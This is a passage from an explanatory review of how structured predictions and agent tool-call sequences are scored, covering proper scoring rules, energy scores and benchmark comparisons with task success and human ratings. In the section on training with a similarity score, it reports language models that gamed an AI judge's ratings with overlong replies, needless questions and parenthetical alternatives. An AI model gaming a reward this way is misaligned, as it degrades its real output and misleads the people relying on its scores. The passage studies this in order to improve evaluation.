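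Mustroph, Kunkler and Rinderle-Ma (2025), in *An Uncertainty-Aware ED-LSTM for Probabilistic Suffix Prediction*, compared the two methods on four real collections of cases and an artificial one. For each unfinished case, they drew 1,000 continuations and averaged their Damerau–Levenshtein similarity to the actual continuation. The table shows results for one of their three training settings.

| Cases | Similarity, likeliest steps | Similarity, sampled steps | Length error, likeliest | Length error, sampled |
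|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software help desk | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Laboratory tests | 0.67 | 0.54 | 3.49 | 3.63 |
| Repair shop (artificial) | 0.85 | 0.74 | 1.08 | 1.43 |
| Loan applications | 0.21 | 0.31 | 40.83 | 11.42 |
| Hospital patients with sepsis | 0.11 | 0.12 | 8.80 | 6.83 |

On the help-desk cases, sampling lowered the score by 0.17, although the same trained network made both forecasts, so the lower score does not show that the sampled forecasts came from a worse model of the help desk. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the sampling procedure also switched off a random 10% of the network's connections, but this was a mild disturbance.

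Sampling scored higher in the last two rows. This is consistent with the arithmetic, which shows only that *some* fixed prediction does at least as well as sampling. The sequence built from the most likely steps may not be that prediction, and *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring* (2025) notes that it may not even be the most likely sequence. Suppose a conversation continues with a statement 60% of the time and a question 40% of the time. Four acts are equally likely to follow the statement, while an answer follows 90% of questions. Choosing the most likely step each time gives the statement and one of the four acts, a sequence with a probability of 15%. The question followed by an answer has a probability of 36%.

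Repetition makes this worse. If a step has a 60% chance of happening again each time and a 40% chance of ending the case, it repeats 1.5 more times on average. A forecast that always takes the most likely step will keep repeating it until the program reaches its length limit. This probably happened with the loan applications, where such forecasts got the length wrong by 41 steps on average. In another training setting, their length error was only 14 steps, about the same as for sampled forecasts, and they scored higher (0.35 against 0.28).

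Ali, Dumas and Milani (2023), in *Enhancing the Accuracy of Predictors of Activity Sequences of Business Processes*, found a similar split across 15 collections of cases. Always choosing the most likely next step gave the highest similarity, or tied for it, on seven collections, mostly those with short cases. Random choice scored highest on only a few, although an earlier study by Camargo and others had found that it improved accuracy. Ali and colleagues' method, which makes a step less likely to be chosen the more often it has occurred, also scored highest or tied on seven. It did best on long cases with many kinds of steps, where false repetitions do the most damage. Better sequence predictions did not clearly improve estimates of how long a case would take.

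The way a forecaster turns probabilities into one sequence can change the score as much as the choice of model, which complicates comparisons between models. *Decision-Aware Suffix Prediction and Reasoning of Business Processes* (Mustroph and Rinderle-Ma, 2026) compares three networks in a single table. On help-desk cases, the first network's score of 0.644 comes from the most likely steps, the second's 0.868 from the highest-ranked of several candidate sequences, and the third's 0.827 from the average over 100 samples. The third network may well be better than its rank suggests.

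The main comparison is between each network's scores before and after rules learned from past decisions adjust its probabilities, which is fairer. But an adjustment that only concentrates the probabilities on fewer steps can also raise the average similarity of samples. On travel-expense claims, similarity rose from 0.774 to 0.840 for sampled forecasts and from 0.889 to 0.931 for forecasts that use the most likely step. Concentration alone can't explain the gain in the most-likely-step forecasts, because they change only if the most likely step changes. For the sampled forecasts, we can't tell from the similarity score how much of the gain came from better knowledge.

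### Training on a similarity score

Training a model on a similarity score can make the model worse. Gandhi and colleagues found this in an experiment with Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model with 3 billion parameters. They used DailyDialog, a collection of about 13,000 short conversations that people wrote to resemble everyday talk. The model saw the conversation so far and had to produce the next turn.

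They trained four versions of it. Two versions learned from a judge's ratings of how well their replies captured the meaning of the real reply and how much of its information they included. The other two learned to give the real reply a higher probability. In each pair, only one version wrote out its reasoning before replying.

The judge's ratings rose to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it. The version with the higher ratings also lost more log-probability:

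| Training | Reasons first | Mean log-probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's ratings | no | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's ratings | yes | −10.2 | 0% |
| Probability of real replies | no | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Probability of real replies | yes | −1.24 | 49.75% |

These log-probabilities are presumably averages per token (a word or part of a word). If so, the original model gave the tokens in the real replies a typical probability of about 3%, and the best-trained version gave them about 29%.

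For the versions that reason first, the probability of a reply depends on the reasoning that comes before it. The training method averages the log-probability over several attempts at reasoning, and this average is never higher than the logarithm of the average probability. If Gandhi and colleagues also used this average in their final test, the fall to −10.2 looks worse than it was, and −1.24 is a cautious estimate.

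The win rates come from two people who compared the models' replies with the real ones, without knowing which was which, and chose the more natural and appropriate. A rate of 50% would mean that they had no preference. With only 100 replies per model, a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points even if all 200 ratings were independent, so the difference between 47.25% and 49.75% could easily be chance. The gap between the original model and the two likelihood-trained versions is more convincing, and the result for the judge-trained versions, which never won, is not in doubt.

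Models trained on the judge's scores wrote very long replies, repeated details from the conversation, asked unnecessary questions and sometimes put several alternative replies in parentheses. Including alternatives allows a single reply to be scored on the best of several predictions. Filters and a reward for suitable length stopped some of these behaviours but led to new ones.

The judge was a copy of the small model, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from a weak judge. Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.5 was harder to fool with the same tricks, but Gandhi and colleagues didn't use it for training because of the cost. They had also dropped ratings of style and intention, since even Claude's ratings of these correlated only weakly with people's (about 0.35).

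Even with a perfect judge, any similarity reward can be expected to lower log-probability somewhat. If several replies are possible, a model trained only on similarity does best by settling on the one closest to the real replies on average, so the probability of all the others falls. The raters never preferred the judge-trained replies, probably because of the judge's mistakes. Settling on one reply can't explain that result, since a reply close to what people usually say should sound natural.

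Comparing log-probabilities alone would also favor the two versions trained to raise them. The human ratings are therefore more independent evidence, although the sample is small.

### Proper scoring rules

Meteorologists met this problem long before there were language models, because a forecaster paid by a badly chosen score can profit from stating probabilities that they don't believe. A *proper scoring rule* removes that incentive. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define it as follows. Let S(P, Q) be the expected penalty for stating the probabilities P when the true ones are Q. The rule is proper if

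S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use rewards instead of penalties, which turns the inequality around. Papers follow both conventions, so readers have to check whether a high score is good.

The log score and the *Brier score* are both strictly proper. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the two-label example, the model that assigns a probability of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and the model that assigns 1 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30. Lower Brier scores are better, so the correct model ranks first.

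A rule that scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the actual outcome is not proper. It gives the correct model 0.58 and the constant model 0.70, the same scores as agreement between samples. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses this rule as an example of a measure that favours overconfident models. The log score avoids the problem only because it takes the logarithm of that probability, which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions.

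### Scoring a model from its samples

Calculating a log score requires the probability that the model gave to the real outcome. Many commercial language models return text but not the probability of a reply that somebody else wrote. Other systems draw samples through a process whose probabilities nobody can calculate.

The *energy score*, which Gneiting and Raftery introduced, needs only samples. It is

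the average distance from the model's samples to the real outcome − ½ × the average distance between two of the model's samples.

Ordinary similarity scoring uses only the first part of the energy score, the average distance between the model's samples and the real turn. The second part subtracts half the average distance between the samples themselves, which gives the model credit for variety. In the two-label example, let the distance be 0 if two turns have the same label and 1 if they don't. The correct model's samples differ from the real turn 42% of the time and from each other 42% of the time, so its energy score is 0.42 − 0.21 = 0.21. The constant model's samples differ from the real turn 30% of the time and never from each other, so its score is 0.30 − 0 = 0.30. Lower is better, so the correct model scores better, even though each comparison only checks whether two labels match.

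With a limited number of samples, the distance between samples should be averaged only over pairs of different samples, using the formula in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (2026). Including each sample's distance of 0 from itself would understate the samples' variety and give the model too little credit for it.

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* uses a closely related method for a language model whose probabilities can't feasibly be computed. The method draws two samples, adds 1 for each that matches the real text, and subtracts 1 if the samples match each other. On average, this equals a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. In the two-label example, the average is 0.58 for the correct model and 0.40 for the constant one. The paper applies the method to runs of one to four tokens and combines the results. On conventional language models,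 this score and the usual likelihood measure ranked models and training stages almost identically (the rank correlation was −0.991, negative because lower is better on the likelihood measure).

Exact matches become too rare in longer outputs. In a ten-turn conversation with our two labels, even two samples from the correct model match only 0.4% of the time, so a reliable average would take thousands of samples. Using edit distance in the energy score instead would give credit for near misses, but the score would no longer be proper.

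Suppose a conversation is either a question and an answer (QA) or an answer and a question (AQ), with equal probability. The correct model's samples are on average one edit from the real conversation and one edit from each other, so its energy score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A wrong model produces Q, QAQ and AQA equally often, none of which can occur. Each is one edit from both real conversations, so the average distance to the real conversation is still 1. But they are two edits from one another, so the average distance between samples is 4/3 and the energy score is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. Lower energy scores are better, so the wrong model is rated above the correct one.

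Counting the positions that differ avoids this problem, but it gives a model that produces QQ, QA, AQ and AA equally often the same score as the correct model (0.5), even though real conversations never have two questions in a row. The scores match because both models have a question half the time in each position. Researchers who want to use an energy score for structured outputs therefore need to check which distances keep it proper and which features of the structure it can detect.

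### Limits of proper scores

Proper scores guarantee that the correct model comes first, but real comparisons are nearly always between models that are all wrong. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can then disagree, even with unlimited data. Suppose people make a statement with probability 0.7 and ask a question otherwise, and one model gives a statement probability 0.99 while another gives it 0.40. The Brier score, where lower is better, slightly prefers the first model (0.294 against 0.300). The log score, where higher is better, clearly prefers the second (−0.79 against −1.39), because it penalizes the first model heavily whenever somebody asks a question. Neither ranking is a mistake, since the two scores penalize overconfidence differently.

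A model can get a very low log score and still be useful in other ways. In Kümmerer and Bethge's comparison, one eye-movement model scored 47 bits per fixation below a uniform guess because its designers had added a selection step after training, which left some real fixations with almost no probability. Yet the model ranked the real next fixation above a random point in the image 74% of the time. Kümmerer and Bethge recommend log scores for training and testing, but prefer this ranking measure for comparing models that don't produce real probabilities or that were developed on other data.

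A model can also have a high likelihood without predicting what its users care about. Suppose a company wants to know whether customers will accept an offer, and half of them do. Knowing the answer in advance can improve the log-probability of a reply by 0.69 nats on average. At −1.72 nats per token, a 15-token reply has a total log-probability of about −26 nats. A model that learns how customers phrase and punctuate their messages could therefore gain far more than one that learns whether they will accept.

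The company could instead score the predicted probability of acceptance directly with the Brier score, or add that score to the likelihood. *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* proves that a weighted average of a strictly proper score and any other proper score is strictly proper, as long as the strictly proper one has nonzero weight. So a score can emphasise the outcome that matters without rewarding distorted probabilities.

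Sometimes users need only a single best guess. If statements make up 70% of turns, a help desk that must prepare one reply in advance should prepare for a statement, and agreement is the right measure of how often that preparation is useful. The correct model will also be right 70% of the time if it outputs its most likely label instead of sampling.

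## Benchmark comparisons of graded scores with correctness, task success and human ratings

Researchers can compare a graded score with a stricter measure when a task has one right answer or a result that a program can check. Several recent benchmarks do this for data structures and tool use. Their graded scores often rank the models correctly, but the same score can correspond to very different success rates.

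### The same score for different accuracy

In DSR-Bench, He and colleagues had models carry out operations on data structures such as queues and search trees. Their main results count only exactly right answers, but they also calculated a score from edit distance for three structures: red–black trees, which are search trees that rebalance themselves as they grow; k-d trees, which organise points in space by repeatedly splitting them at the median; and geometric graphs, which link points in space. The averages come from 30 problems per structure and three runs.

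| Structure | Exactly right | Average graded score | Answers with a normalised distance above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red–black tree | 14% | 0.66 | 13.3% |
| K-d tree | 4% | 0.66 | 0% |
| Geometric graph | 0% | 0.67 | 10% |

The model in this comparison had almost the same graded scores for all three structures, although it got one in seven red–black trees exactly right and none of the graphs. He and colleagues don't name the model.

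A tree score of 0.66 also sounds better than it is, because He and colleagues divide by the combined size of both trees. If each tree has ten nodes, that score could mean that about seven of the predicted nodes hold the wrong value.

With this denominator, two trees of the same shape are never more than 0.5 apart, so an answer with the right shape and every point in the wrong place would not have counted as a large error. The 0% in the last column therefore does not rule out such answers, although He and colleagues take it as a sign that the k-d trees contained no large errors.

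Another score was based on single-character edits to the written answer. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.87 both on a series of operations on a heap (a tree that keeps its largest or smallest value at the top) and on building red–black trees, but it got 58% of the heap answers exactly right and only 12% of the red–black trees. On B+ trees, another kind of search tree, its average score was lower, at 0.79, but it got 27% exactly right.

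Formatting explains part of this. The list [1,3,6] has seven characters, including brackets and commas. If it is the right answer, [0,0,0] gets every number wrong but still scores 1 − 3/7 = 0.57, because only three characters differ. Longer and more heavily formatted answers let a model get more characters right without solving the problem. He et al. therefore kept exact accuracy as their main measure and recommend the character score only as a secondary one, mainly for comparing models on the same task with answers of similar length.

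Graded scores can help distinguish models when exact match cannot. On k-d trees, exact match hardly separated four of the models that He and colleagues tested, because three got no tree right and the fourth, Qwen3-8B, got 1%. Their character scores were 0.66 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.53 for GPT-4.1, 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.10 for Qwen3-8B. (He and colleagues label these figures as distances, but they make sense only as similarities.) The first three models usually picked a point a place or two away from the median, and one such error near the top makes the whole tree wrong. Qwen3-8B made formatting errors in 43% of its answers and often invented points. These differences are useful to someone trying to improve the models, even though none of the four is of practical use for building k-d trees.

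### Good rankings and low success

Geographic information systems (GIS) are programs for analysing maps and other spatial data. In *GISAgentBench*, Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues (2026) turned questions from a forum for GIS users into 349 tasks. One task is to calculate how much of the area within 400 metres of each New York census tract is covered by parks. The reference solutions take 11.7 tool calls on average. A model solves a task only if its output file matches the reference file within a small tolerance.

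| Model | Tasks solved | Closeness of the output | Closeness of numbers in matched rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.7% | 0.663 | 0.903 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.5% | 0.606 | 0.859 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.5% | 0.595 | 0.888 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 0.538 | 0.878 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.8% | 0.436 | 0.885 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.3% | 0.380 | 0.880 |

Pothuri and colleagues also compared each model's tool calls with the reference calls, by broad category. The models covered 68–83% of the required operations but solved only 12–33% of the tasks. Yet across the six models, coverage and task success had a correlation of 0.99. The output closeness shown in the table correlates with success just as strongly.

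These results are compatible because a correlation measures how closely the models follow a straight line, not where the line lies. Halving every score or adding 0.3 to it would leave the correlation unchanged. Along this line, the share of tasks solved rises by about 20 percentage points for every 15 points of coverage. If the line continued in both directions, a model with 59% coverage would solve no tasks, and one with full coverage would solve only 56%. Both figures are speculative because they lie outside the observed range, but they show why 83% coverage can't be read as "83% of the way to doing the job".

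Much of the gap comes from task length. An agent with a 90% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, would complete a 12-step task 28% of the time. With an 83% chance per step, it would complete the task 11% of the time. The best model solved 33% of the tasks, so its errors were probably concentrated in the harder ones, or some tasks could be solved without all the reference operations.

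A high correlation across models may also reflect little more than general ability. In DSR-Bench, none of the 13 models got more than 11% right on the k-d heap, a heap for points in space. Yet He and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 between scores on this task and scores on TableBench, a test of questions about real-world tables, for the six models with results on both. Stronger models do better at both, but the k-d heap score would be a poor estimate of how many questions about tables a model can answer.

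The correlation is also little evidence that the score can separate models with similar success rates. The success rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro differ by 2 percentage points, or seven tasks. If their successes were unrelated, the standard error of that difference would be about 3.4 points. Six models with success rates from 12% to 33% can produce a near-perfect correlation even if the score isn't a reliable guide to which of two leading models is better.

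A score that ranks models well may not rank tasks by how often models succeed at them. In GISAgentBench, the terrain and water-flow tasks had the highest average output closeness of the five task types (0.57) but the second-lowest success rate (20%). Pothuri and colleagues explain that these long calculations tend to finish but give results just outside the tolerance. A planner who needs a rough map of steep slopes might accept such a result, but someone checking whether a building lies within a flood zone might not.

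The score in the last column of the table doesn't even rank the models well. GPT-OSS-120B scores higher on its numbers than Claude Opus 4.6, which solved more than twice as many tasks. This score covers only rows that the program could match with the reference, so leaving out rows doesn't lower it. A model that completes only the easy part of a table can therefore score higher than one that attempts all of it.

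Pothuri and colleagues classified notes on 1,381 failed runs to find out why models failed. Some runs had several problems. A required operation was missing in 28.3% of the runs. In 18.4%, the model performed the right operations in the wrong order, for example by changing the resolution of an elevation map after calculating slopes from it instead of before. A score based only on which operations occurred can't detect errors in their order. In another 14.1%, the model performed every required operation in a valid order but still produced a wrong file, for reasons that couldn't be determined from the tool names.

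### Tool calls and completed tasks

Suppose a customer-service agent has to look up an order (O), look up the refund policy (P) and then issue a refund (R). Exact matching accepts only O P R. In-order matching also allows extra calls in between, and unordered matching accepts the required calls in any order. The table shows the results of these rules and the usual Levenshtein similarity, using tool names alone.

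| Agent's calls | Exact | In order | Unordered | Levenshtein | Refund handled correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P O R | no | no | yes | 0.33 | yes |
| O P P R | no | yes | yes | 0.75 | yes |
| R O P | no | no | yes | 0.33 | no, refunded before checking |
| O P R, wrong amount | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | no |

None of the four measures matches the last column in every case. The Levenshtein score is the same for a harmless swap of two lookups as for a refund issued before the checks, and it is highest for the run that paid the wrong amount. Comparing the arguments as well would reveal the wrong amount, but distinguishing the harmless swap from the premature refund requires knowing which calls depend on which.

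One way to record this is to group the calls by turn, because a model can make several calls at once before it sees any results. Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, describe how their toolkit AuditKIT does so. They give an example of three runs that have the same F1 score for their calls but differ in turn structure. The same thing happens in the refund example if the reference groups the two lookups in one turn and puts the refund in the next:

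| Agent's turns | F1 | Parallel recall | Parallel precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| O and P together, then R | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| O, then P, then R | 1 | 0 | not scored |
| O, P and R together | 1 | 1 | 0 |

*Parallel recall* is the share of groups of calls in the reference that the agent also made in a single turn. *Parallel precision* is the share of the agent's groups that don't mix calls from different reference turns. The agent with a recall of 0 is slower than necessary, but its refund may be correct. The agent with a precision of 0 issued the refund before it could have read the policy. Arora and colleagues point out, though, that a list of calls doesn't show whether the agent used the results.

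The way a program pairs calls can also cause it to score correct calls as errors. Suppose the reference contains a hotel search for Paris and another for Paris in May, and the agent makes both, starting with the one for May. If the program allows extra arguments, the agent's May search fits either reference call. A greedy program, which takes the first fit, may pair it with the general search. The agent's other search then can't match the remaining reference call, because it lacks the month, and F1 falls to 0.5 for a perfect run. AuditKIT avoids this with optimal matching. Arora and colleagues reviewed the code of other evaluation tools and found that three pair calls greedily.

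*CostBench* shows how much a successful run can differ from the reference. Its agents plan trips using tools that each have a price. Some tools perform one step and others combine several, so many sequences of tools lead to the same result, and the reference is the cheapest sequence. In one example, the reference uses two combined tools and costs 83.40, while the agent completes the task with three other tools for 84.33, only 1.1% more. The edit distance is 3 and the normalised distance is 1, so the similarity is 0.

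The main results follow the same pattern. The table gives results for some of the ten models on five-step tasks. Both columns leave out runs that never reached the final step.

| Model | Same calls as the reference | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 94.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.8% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 90.3% |

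GPT-4o rarely found the cheapest route but nearly always got the right answer, so a sequence score of 0 doesn't imply failure. It overspent by 1.18 on average, on tasks for which five single-step tools cost about 100 in total. GPT-5 found the cheapest route more often than it got the right answer. If both rates refer to the same runs, at least 3.4% of those runs had a sequence score of 1, meaning they made exactly the reference calls, and still ended with the wrong answer.

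Across all ten models, the correlation between the two columns is about 0.6, much weaker than the 0.99 in GISAgentBench. When the tasks grew from five steps to eight, Gemini 2.5 Pro's exact-match rate fell from 84% to 35%, but its rate of correct answers fell only from 94% to 91%. The longer tasks offered more routes, which made the cheapest one harder to find. *CostBench* is meant to test whether agents find the cheapest plan, and its low match rates are informative about that, but they are a poor guide to whether an agent can plan the trip at all.

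Raw and length-normalized edit distance rank GPT-4o differently against a simple rule that always picks the tool with the lowest price per step. GPT-4o's calls averaged 2.45 edits from the reference, compared with 2.20 for the rule. After division by the length of the longer sequence, GPT-4o did better, at 0.68 against 0.75, probably because its sequences were longer and each edit counted for less.

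### Several valid routes

Scoring against a single reference sequence penalises agents for harmless differences in order. Suppose a task needs three independent lookups followed by a calculation, so the lookups can be done in six equally good orders. An agent that makes the right calls but picks the lookup order at random will match the reference one time in six. Each of the other five orders is two edits away from the four-call reference and scores 0.5, so the agent's average Levenshtein similarity is (1 + 5 × 0.5)/6 = 0.58. An agent that always follows the reference order but gets one of the four tools wrong scores higher, at 0.75.

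*Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two scoring methods score equally correct runs alike. The researchers took human-made solutions to tasks that involve images and several tools, and used GPT-4o to generate other valid orders of the same tool calls. Three language models checked the results. A person reviewed a random sample and agreed with 98.79% of it.

The paper's own method, TRACE, needs no reference route. It lists the result of every tool call, then uses a judging model to identify which results were necessary for the final answer. The efficiency score is the share of results judged necessary, so an agent that needed four of its five results gets 0.8. The other method, PIPA, uses a judging model to check whether each step is consistent with the state of the task so far. Every run in the test was correct and had no wasted steps, so a good efficiency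 score should be close to 100 on a 0 to 100 scale and hardly vary between orders.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, TRACE averaged 98.7 (standard deviation 1.3) and PIPA averaged 77.3 (10.0). With the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE averaged 79.1 (8.7) and PIPA averaged 24.9 (12.9). PIPA's scores fell when an agent handled several input files in parallel, because a step about one file often didn't continue the step before it. So scoring without a reference doesn't automatically solve the problem of multiple routes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PIPA, which measures consistency rather than efficiency, but a consistency score still shouldn't depend on which of two images the agent opens first.

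TRACE detects unnecessary steps only among those the agent took, and doesn't look for a shorter route that the agent missed. Its efficiency score is also a poor guide to success. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 93.5% efficiency in successful runs and 88.4% in failed ones. An agent that does almost nothing can also score well, because it wastes few steps and makes few false statements. Mistral-7B had an efficiency of 95.2% in its failed runs, although its overall accuracy on the tasks was only 1.5%. It also scored 0.999 for avoiding unsupported claims, because it tended to stop when it couldn't continue.

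A more direct remedy is to list the acceptable routes, as AuditKIT does, which would give full marks to all six orders in the example above. The list can become long, since five independent lookups can be made in 120 orders, but an author can often write down which calls depend on which instead of listing every order. Routes that differ in more than order, such as using a map service instead of an address database, still have to be listed one by one.

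Arora and colleagues warn that such scores are inflated, because the program chooses the route based on what the agent did. Suppose the refund policy doesn't apply to small orders, so the benchmark's author adds O R as a second acceptable route. An agent then skips the policy check for a large order. Its F1 is 0.80 against O P R and 1.00 against O R, so it gets a perfect score despite the mistake. The author could avoid this by listing only the routes that are valid in each case, but that takes much more work.

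The warning applies mainly to partial credit. If every listed route is valid for the case, an agent that follows one exactly deserves full marks, even though the program chose that route afterwards. But an agent that follows none of them gets credit for resembling whichever is closest. Cautious benchmark designers could therefore use the list to decide whether a run is valid, and separately report the graded score against a single route.

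All measures also need to use the same route. If a program took the best F1 from one route and the best order score from another, the two scores together would not describe any actual run. AuditKIT chooses one route per task, mainly by F1, and uses it for every comparison. It also records its choice, so readers can check whether a high average depends on a route that few people would consider normal.

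Arora and colleagues would rather base the main result on what the agent achieved, such as the final state of a database, and use the sequence scores to find out what went wrong. I expect this to work well for most tasks with a clear result, but the final state may not show that the agent followed a bad procedure. If a customer is entitled to a refund, an agent that pays it before checking eligibility leaves the database in the same state as one that checks first. For tasks where the procedure matters, such as approving a payment or handling medical data, the agent must also make the calls in the right order to be correct.

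### Errors in the strict measure

A graded score can be much higher than a strict one without being too generous, because the strict score may count formatting differences as errors. In one of the studies by Arora and colleagues, three language models classified 100 sentences as positive or negative. Llama-2-13B matched the correct label in 58% of cases, and Qwen2.5-14B in 90%. After a program extracted the label from the surrounding text, these figures rose to 91% and 96%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 93%, so Qwen2.5-14B overtook it. The models' answers had not changed, so most of Llama-2-13B's apparent errors came from formatting.

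References can be wrong as well. A language model wrote the reference solutions for GISAgentBench, and three experts who reviewed them by hand found mistakes that the automatic checks had missed, such as a slope calculated from elevation data in the wrong coordinate system. Of the failed runs analysed, 13.8% were on tasks that every model failed in the same way, which Pothuri and colleagues take as a sign of a problem with the task rather than the models. The benchmark may therefore be at fault for some of the 67% of tasks that the best model failed, although this would not change the overall results much.

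Task success also depends on how many attempts are made and how many must succeed. If an agent succeeds in six of ten trials, three trials chosen at random from the ten have a 97% chance of including at least one success and a 17% chance of all being successes. Arora and colleagues report both kinds of figure, since the first matters to a programmer who can discard bad attempts, while something closer to the second matters to a bank that processes every payment once. GISAgentBench ran each model only once per task, so its results can't show how reliable the models are on tasks they sometimes solve.

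### Comparing scores with human judgement

Many structured outputs have no result that a program can check, so researchers often validate a score by comparing it with people's judgements. This can expose serious problems, as it did with the judge-trained replies in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment. A high correlation with human ratings is reassuring but leaves several things untested.

Validation studies often mix very good and very bad outputs, which are easy to tell apart, so a high correlation with human ratings may not show that a score can distinguish outputs of similar quality. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.90 with human ratings on such a mixture. If the quality of the outputs varied only a quarter as much and the score's errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall to 0.46. A score validated on a mixture of old and new models may therefore be of little help in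 choosing between two new ones.

A score can also correlate highly with human ratings just because both differ between models. For example, one model's outputs might average a rating of 4 and a score of 0.80, and another's a rating of 2 and a score of 0.50. Within each model, ratings and scores are unrelated, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.075. If half of the outputs come from each model, the overall correlation is 0.80. The score would still be useless for picking the best of several drafts from the same model. Calculating the correlation separately for each model would reveal this.

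Disagreement among raters limits how highly a score can correlate with their ratings. If two people's ratings have a correlation of 0.64 and their errors are independent, even a score that measured quality perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.80 (the square root of 0.64) with one person's ratings. A correlation of 0.60 might then be fairly good, but it's hard to judge without knowing how closely the raters agree.

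Human raters may also miss the errors that matter most, such as a wrong figure in a fluent answer about a company's finances. Arora and colleagues compared two models on 100 questions about an NVIDIA annual report. Llama-3.1-8B had the higher BERTScore, which here measured similarity to the relevant excerpt (0.87 against 0.79). Llama-2-13B gave the right first number slightly more often (41% against 38%) and got a slightly higher rating from a judging model (0.87 against 0.83). The last two differences are within the margin of error, and the number check is crude, since it treats "$26.97 billion" and "26,974 million" as different. But the 8B model's 0.08 lead in BERTScore did not show that it got more numbers right.

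Instead of collecting ratings, researchers can plant known errors and count how many a method finds. Kim, Park and colleagues inserted needless steps into correct runs and asked judging models to identify them. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 94.6% of the steps correctly with TRACE's list of tool results, and 86.1% when it read the whole run without the list. On a second set of tasks, where the runs contained no written reasoning, the list made almost no difference (85.8% against 86.1%).

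Planted errors have a known right answer, which ratings often don't. But GPT-4o wrote these errors on request, and the unnecessary steps that real agents take may be harder to spot. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret without a chance level. If one step in five is unnecessary, a judge that approves every step is right 80% of the time, and an accuracy of 86% would be only six points better. Reporting separately how many planted errors the judge found and how many good steps it wrongly rejected would avoid this problem.

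## Studies that test next-step predictions against trivial rules

A forecaster can look accurate just because most events follow a routine. Researchers can check for this by giving the same test to a trivial rule, such as one that repeats the last event. Studies of next-step prediction often skip this check. In studies that included it, the rule sometimes matched or beat language models.

### Business records

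*David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (Weytjens and Weber, 2026) used records of seven real business processes. Each case is a sequence of activities, and the task is to predict the next activity, or the end of the case, from the activities so far. The paper's rule predicts the activity that most often followed the most recent one in the training cases, and ignores everything earlier in the case. For example, if supervisors approved 70% of travel claims straight after submission and rejected the rest, the rule predicts approval after every submission.

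They compared this rule with LSTMs (small networks that read a sequence one item at a time), with small Transformers trained from scratch on each log, and with fine-tuned pretrained language models. The language models came from the GPT-2 and Qwen-3 families and had 39 million to 4 billion parameters. Unlike the rule, the networks could use the whole history of the case, the person or unit responsible for each activity, the time elapsed and, for loan applications, the amount of money.

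| Log | Kinds of activity | Share of the ten commonest histories | Language models beat the rule on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications, 2012 | 37 | 24% | yes |
| Loan applications, 2017 | 63 | 14% | yes |
| Building permits | 324 | 5% | no |
| Purchase orders | 41 | 59% | no |
| Prepaid travel costs | 30 | 45% | no |
| Travel permits | 52 | 28% | no |
| Payment requests | 18 | 78% | no |

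The last column averages over all the fine-tuned language models, so the best of them may have beaten the rule on other logs too. The small Transformers trained from scratch often outperformed both the rule and the language models, so some logs contain useful information beyond the last activity. Pretraining on text gave no consistent advantage over training a network of similar size from scratch, and larger or newer language models weren't consistently better.

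No method predicted the building permits log well. Yet it has the lowest uncertainty of the seven logs by the usual measure, with an entropy of only 0.25 bits for the next activity given the history. This low value doesn't show that the log is predictable, because at least two thirds of its histories occur only once. A history that occurs once has only one recorded continuation, so it adds nothing to the measured uncertainty, however hard the next activity was to predict.

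Weytjens and Weber replaced the name of each activity with a code, so the language models couldn't use the meaning of a word like "approve". The experiment therefore tests whether pretraining on text helps with sequences of arbitrary symbols. Models given the real names might do better. The researchers also tested no model larger than 4 billion parameters, so we can't tell from the results how today's much larger models would compare with the rule.

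None of the papers on next-activity prediction that Weytjens and Weber cited included such a simple rule. Fertig, Kirchdorfer and Sesterhenn did not include one either in *Revisiting Predictive Process Monitoring in the Age of Foundation Models* (2026), a later comparison that uses five of the same logs. In their tests, LSTMs and Transformers trained from scratch were the most accurate on all five. On the 2012 loan applications, an LSTM was right 78% of the time and a fine-tuned language model with 2 billion parameters 64%. Weytjens and Weber, by contrast, found that language models were generally more accurate than LSTMs.

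Testing a counting rule in both studies would have helped explain this disagreement. The rule needs no tuning, so a network that scores well below it on the same data probably had poor settings or too little training. Readers can't apply the rule's score from one study to the other because the labels differ. Fertig and colleagues distinguish 24 activities in the 2012 loan applications, while Weytjens and Weber distinguish 37, partly because they treat the start and completion of an activity as different events.

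### Accuracy and macro-F1

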